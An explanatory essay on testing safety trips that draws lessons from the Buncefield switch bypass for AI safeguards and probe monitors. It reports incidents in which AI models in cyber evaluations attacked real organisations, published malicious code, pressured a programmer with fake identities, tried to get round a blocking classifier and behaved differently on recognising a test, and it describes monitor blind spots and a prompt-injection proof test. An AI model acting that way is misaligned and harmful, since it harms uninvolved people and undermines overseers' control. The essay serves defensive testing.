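The Buncefield tank had a high-level switch separate from its gauge, and technicians tested it periodically. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the regulators' account of the causes of the accident, the way they tested the switch could leave it unable to work.

The switch had a check lever with three positions. In normal service the lever was horizontal. Raising it set off the alarm circuit, as if the tank's floating lid had reached the switch. The lowered position was for testing switches that detect low levels, but on a high-level switch it disabled the protection. The design relied on a padlock to hold the lever horizontal.

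TAV Engineering, which made the switch, didn't explain this to Motherwell Control Systems, which installed it. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the lowered position after a test, or fall into it.

A technician who found the lever hanging down at the next test could have raised it, heard the alarm and recorded a pass, even though the switch might not have worked for months. Only a record of the lever's position before the test would have revealed the problem. The test's coverage was also incomplete, because raising the lever didn't show whether the lid would lift the weight that activated the switch.

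On 11 December 2005, the gauge froze at 3:05 a.m. By 5:37, petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and more than 250,000 litres escaped before the explosion just after 6:00. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The Competent Authority points out that the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the site more dependent on the other.

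### Bypasses and management of change

A lowered lever was in effect an unauthorised bypass. IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep running with part of a trip bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Schneider Electric quotes this clause and another, which requires operators to know how long a bypass may last and what to do before ending it. CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, a guide from an American chemical-engineering body, recommends locks on bypass valves, control of the keys, and passwords for programmable devices.

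Staff at Buncefield had broken the rule on substitutes before. By the first week of April 2004, they knew that Tank 912's previous switch didn't work, but they kept using the tank until a new switch arrived on 1 July. A trip out of service for 12 weeks has a PFD of at least 12/52, or 0.23, for that year, however reliable it is the rest of the time. A neighbouring petrol tank ran without a switch for at least nine months.

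Management of change is a formal review done before anyone alters equipment or procedures. The site's safety report required one when staff replaced critical equipment, but nobody did one for the new switch. Reviewers should have asked whether the new design needed a different test procedure, which could have led them to the padlock.

The agent service's specification lets two named people bypass the trip for up to an hour. One such hour a month makes the trip unavailable for about 0.14% of the time. If the probe already misses 0.8% of leaks, the target leaves only 0.2% for all outages combined, and two hour-long bypasses a month would exceed that. If the substitute measure, restricting calls to approved addresses, stopped 9 leaks in 10, each hour of bypass would use up only a tenth as much of the 0.2%.

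### Evaluations with the safeguards off

AI developers have a good reason to bypass safeguards when they measure how dangerous a model is. A classifier that blocks hacking would hide whether the model can hack. They usually replace the safeguards with a sealed test environment, where the model can attack only simulated machines.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in which this substitute was missing. Anthropic told its models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at a test partner had left the connection open, and neither company had checked. The models then broke into the systems of three real organisations while looking for the hidden data that the exercise required them to find.

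Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company that shared its name with the fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

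Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the review missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. In September it revised this view, and it now also attributes them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model dismisses evidence that its surroundings are real. Both explanations can be true. The classifiers were off and the environment was open, so the model's restraint was the only safeguard left, and nobody had shown that it was enough.

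The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of failure, because it had no monitor built to watch its hacking exercise as it ran. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise, for which AISI chose to turn the developers' classifiers off and internet access on. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code, and the programmer refused. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it on 28 July.

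AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. In a plant, this would be a failure of management of change. An unchanged test set-up could become unsafe because a more capable model was running in it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the checks it has added, including rules for outside testers that Anthropic also follows itself.

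| What a bypass needs | What was missing in Anthropic's incidents | Check since added |
|---|---|---|
| A substitute that works | Nobody had verified that the environment was sealed | Testers verify the isolation before every evaluation, and first have the model try to escape under close supervision |
| Someone watching | Staff mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards | A classifier blocks an escape attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person |
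| Clear limits | The prompt described the environment but didn't say where the model could search | Prompts state the limits as instructions |
| Control over who uses it | Anthropic doesn't name this as a cause | Anthropic is building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards |

Testers should also confirm that each exercise can be solved, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted area. AISI is adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and it now requires a justification for internet access each time.

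These measures meet most of IEC's requirements for a bypass. Anthropic's published rules don't set a maximum duration, but ending each task when the classifier fires limits the harm from a single run.

### Testing the agent service through its live path

The service already submits a recorded leak to the scoring software every minute. That is a self-test, and it covers only part of the loop. A proof test has to start where customers' tasks start and end where a stolen key would arrive. It could run as follows:

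1. Send a harmless message from an agent to an outside test address, and confirm that it arrives. Otherwise a broken network could look like a successful trip.
2. Start an ordinary task that leads the agent to a page with planted instructions and gives it a decoy key.
3. Check at the test address that no part of the key has arrived, then check that the task can make no further calls.
4. Record the score, the time taken to stop, the server, and the versions of the model, probe and threshold.
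5. Remove the decoy, and confirm that no bypass is still open.

The log should record the model version that answered, because a provider can serve a different version from the one requested, as Yang found while testing judges for agent actions. The gateway must also treat the test address like any unfamiliar address. If a developer added it to the approved list to make testing easier, the test would take a different route from a real leak.

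For a chatbot, the tester should send a known dangerous request and watch the text that reaches the user's screen. A log entry that reads "generation halted" isn't enough, because the model may have stopped while another program kept sending text it had already stored, just as a valve can leak after its position indicator shows it closed.

One staged leak can reveal a trip that has stopped working completely, but detecting a partial failure takes more. Suppose an update has raised the probe's miss rate from 1% to 11%. The service would need 26 staged leaks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, but a probe that still had a 1% miss rate would also miss at least one of the 26 about 23% of the time. Tracking the probe's scores gives an earlier warning. If staged leaks used to score far above the threshold and now barely cross it, the probe has drifted even if it still catches them all.

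### What live tests miss

A test set can't include attacks invented after it was written, and it becomes less useful each time developers retrain the probe on the leaks the probe missed. The service should keep adding leaks from hired attackers and real incidents, and should withhold some of them from the probe's developers.

Anthropic similarly replayed its incident transcripts through several of its safeguards. The auto-mode classifier checks an agent's actions before they run, and the offline monitor, a language model, reads transcripts afterwards.

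| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's cyber classifier | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto-mode classifier, share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Caught it, but probably only because the model had noted the harm in its reasoning |

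The model's written reasoning led the offline monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated, so the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Invented test cases might never have exposed this fault.

The cyber classifier fired within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions announced a hacking exercise. That result alone showed little about whether it could detect the attack itself. Anthropic therefore also scored the models' actions without the instructions, and the classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript.

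Replays also can't show what an agent does after a block. In a limited number of further runs, Mythos 5 often tried to get around the auto-mode classifier with similar actions, which the classifier also blocked. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target.

An agent may also recognise a test. Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better, which could be because of improved training or awareness of being tested.

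An agent that recognizes a proof test can spoil it in two ways. If the agent suspects a trap and ignores the planted instructions, the trip has faced no demand, so the tester shouldn't record a pass. When an agent follows the instructions in only 40 of 100 staged tasks, only those 40 count as tests. The agent might also leak the decoy key because it believes the key is worthless. Its activations could then differ from those in a real theft, and a probe that catches the staged leak might miss a real one. How much this changes a probe's scores is an open question.

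Testers can reduce the problem by copying real customers' tasks and using decoy keys in the service's usual format. They can also compare the scores of staged leaks with those of any real leaks they find.

### Frozen probes after a model update

Duan's study, the source of the earlier figures on stale probes, gives the most detailed evidence on when to repeat these tests. Its 2,520 cases covered two models (Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B), twelve updates, four kinds of monitor, six layers and five training runs.

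Across all the quantization methods, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases, compared with the 43% to 54% already given for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also left nearly 14% of probes with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable, while quantization left none. The worst results came from fine-tuning a model that was already quantized.

The monitors differed as much as the updates did. The table covers all updates, with 630 cases for each monitor.

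| What the probe detects | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them | 8% | 0% |

The probe for personal information is the closest to one that detects stolen credentials, since both look for specific details in a text. That is a bad sign for the agent service. In a smaller comparison of 12 cases, probes that read the model's responses lost 0.08 of AUC, compared with 0.03 for those that read prompts. This is also discouraging, because the service's probe reads the agent's own calls.

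Duan suspects that part of the damage to the personal-information probes came from updates that retrained how the model handles such information. But safety fine-tuning left the last probe in the table fairly stable, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always disable its monitor.

The probes failed mostly because the signal had moved. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Realigning the activations takes less work than training new probes. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied it before the frozen probe. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. As a control, Duan also fitted a map to shuffled pairs of activations, and this map made the probes worse.

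A case counted as "repaired" if it regained half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, which is a lenient definition. The personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original AUC, but the service would still have to check its miss rate and false trips at the actual threshold. It would also have to save the old model's activations before retiring that model.

Both models are small and open, and every probe was linear, so the percentages may not apply to a large commercial model or a more complex probe. The high-stakes examples were synthetic, and three of the five quantization methods ran only on Qwen. Still, the gap between quantization and fine-tuning appeared in both models. This supports Duan's advice to retest after any fine-tuning, though quantization also needs at least a quick check.

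### Testing at every update

The earlier formula, PFD = m + (1 − m)a, shows how much the timing of these tests matters. Suppose the service tests its trip every 30 days, and 10% of those intervals contain an update that disables the probe. The update can come at any moment, so on average the probe is dead for half of the interval:

a = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

With a miss rate of 1%,

PFD = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595

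The trip misses about 6% of leaks instead of 1%, so about three keys a month get out instead of one every two months. As before, the formula overstates the harm from a typical update, because a stale probe rarely misses every leak.

The service doesn't release a model until someone has tested the probe on it, which removes most of this risk. Even if the service had to switch models and finished the test an hour later, *a* would be only 0.1 × 1/720, or 0.00014.

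Incomplete test coverage matters here, as it does for a valve. If the test missed 1 disabling update in 100 and the failure went unnoticed for six months, a would be 0.1 × 0.01 × 6 = 0.006, and the PFD would be about 0.016. The periodic tests, with new staged leaks each time, are therefore still necessary.

Operators who rent a model may not know when the provider updates it. The gateway can compare the version attached to each answer with the versions that have passed a test, and treat any other version as a loss of signal. If the provider changes the model without changing its version label, only the regular tests can detect the change.
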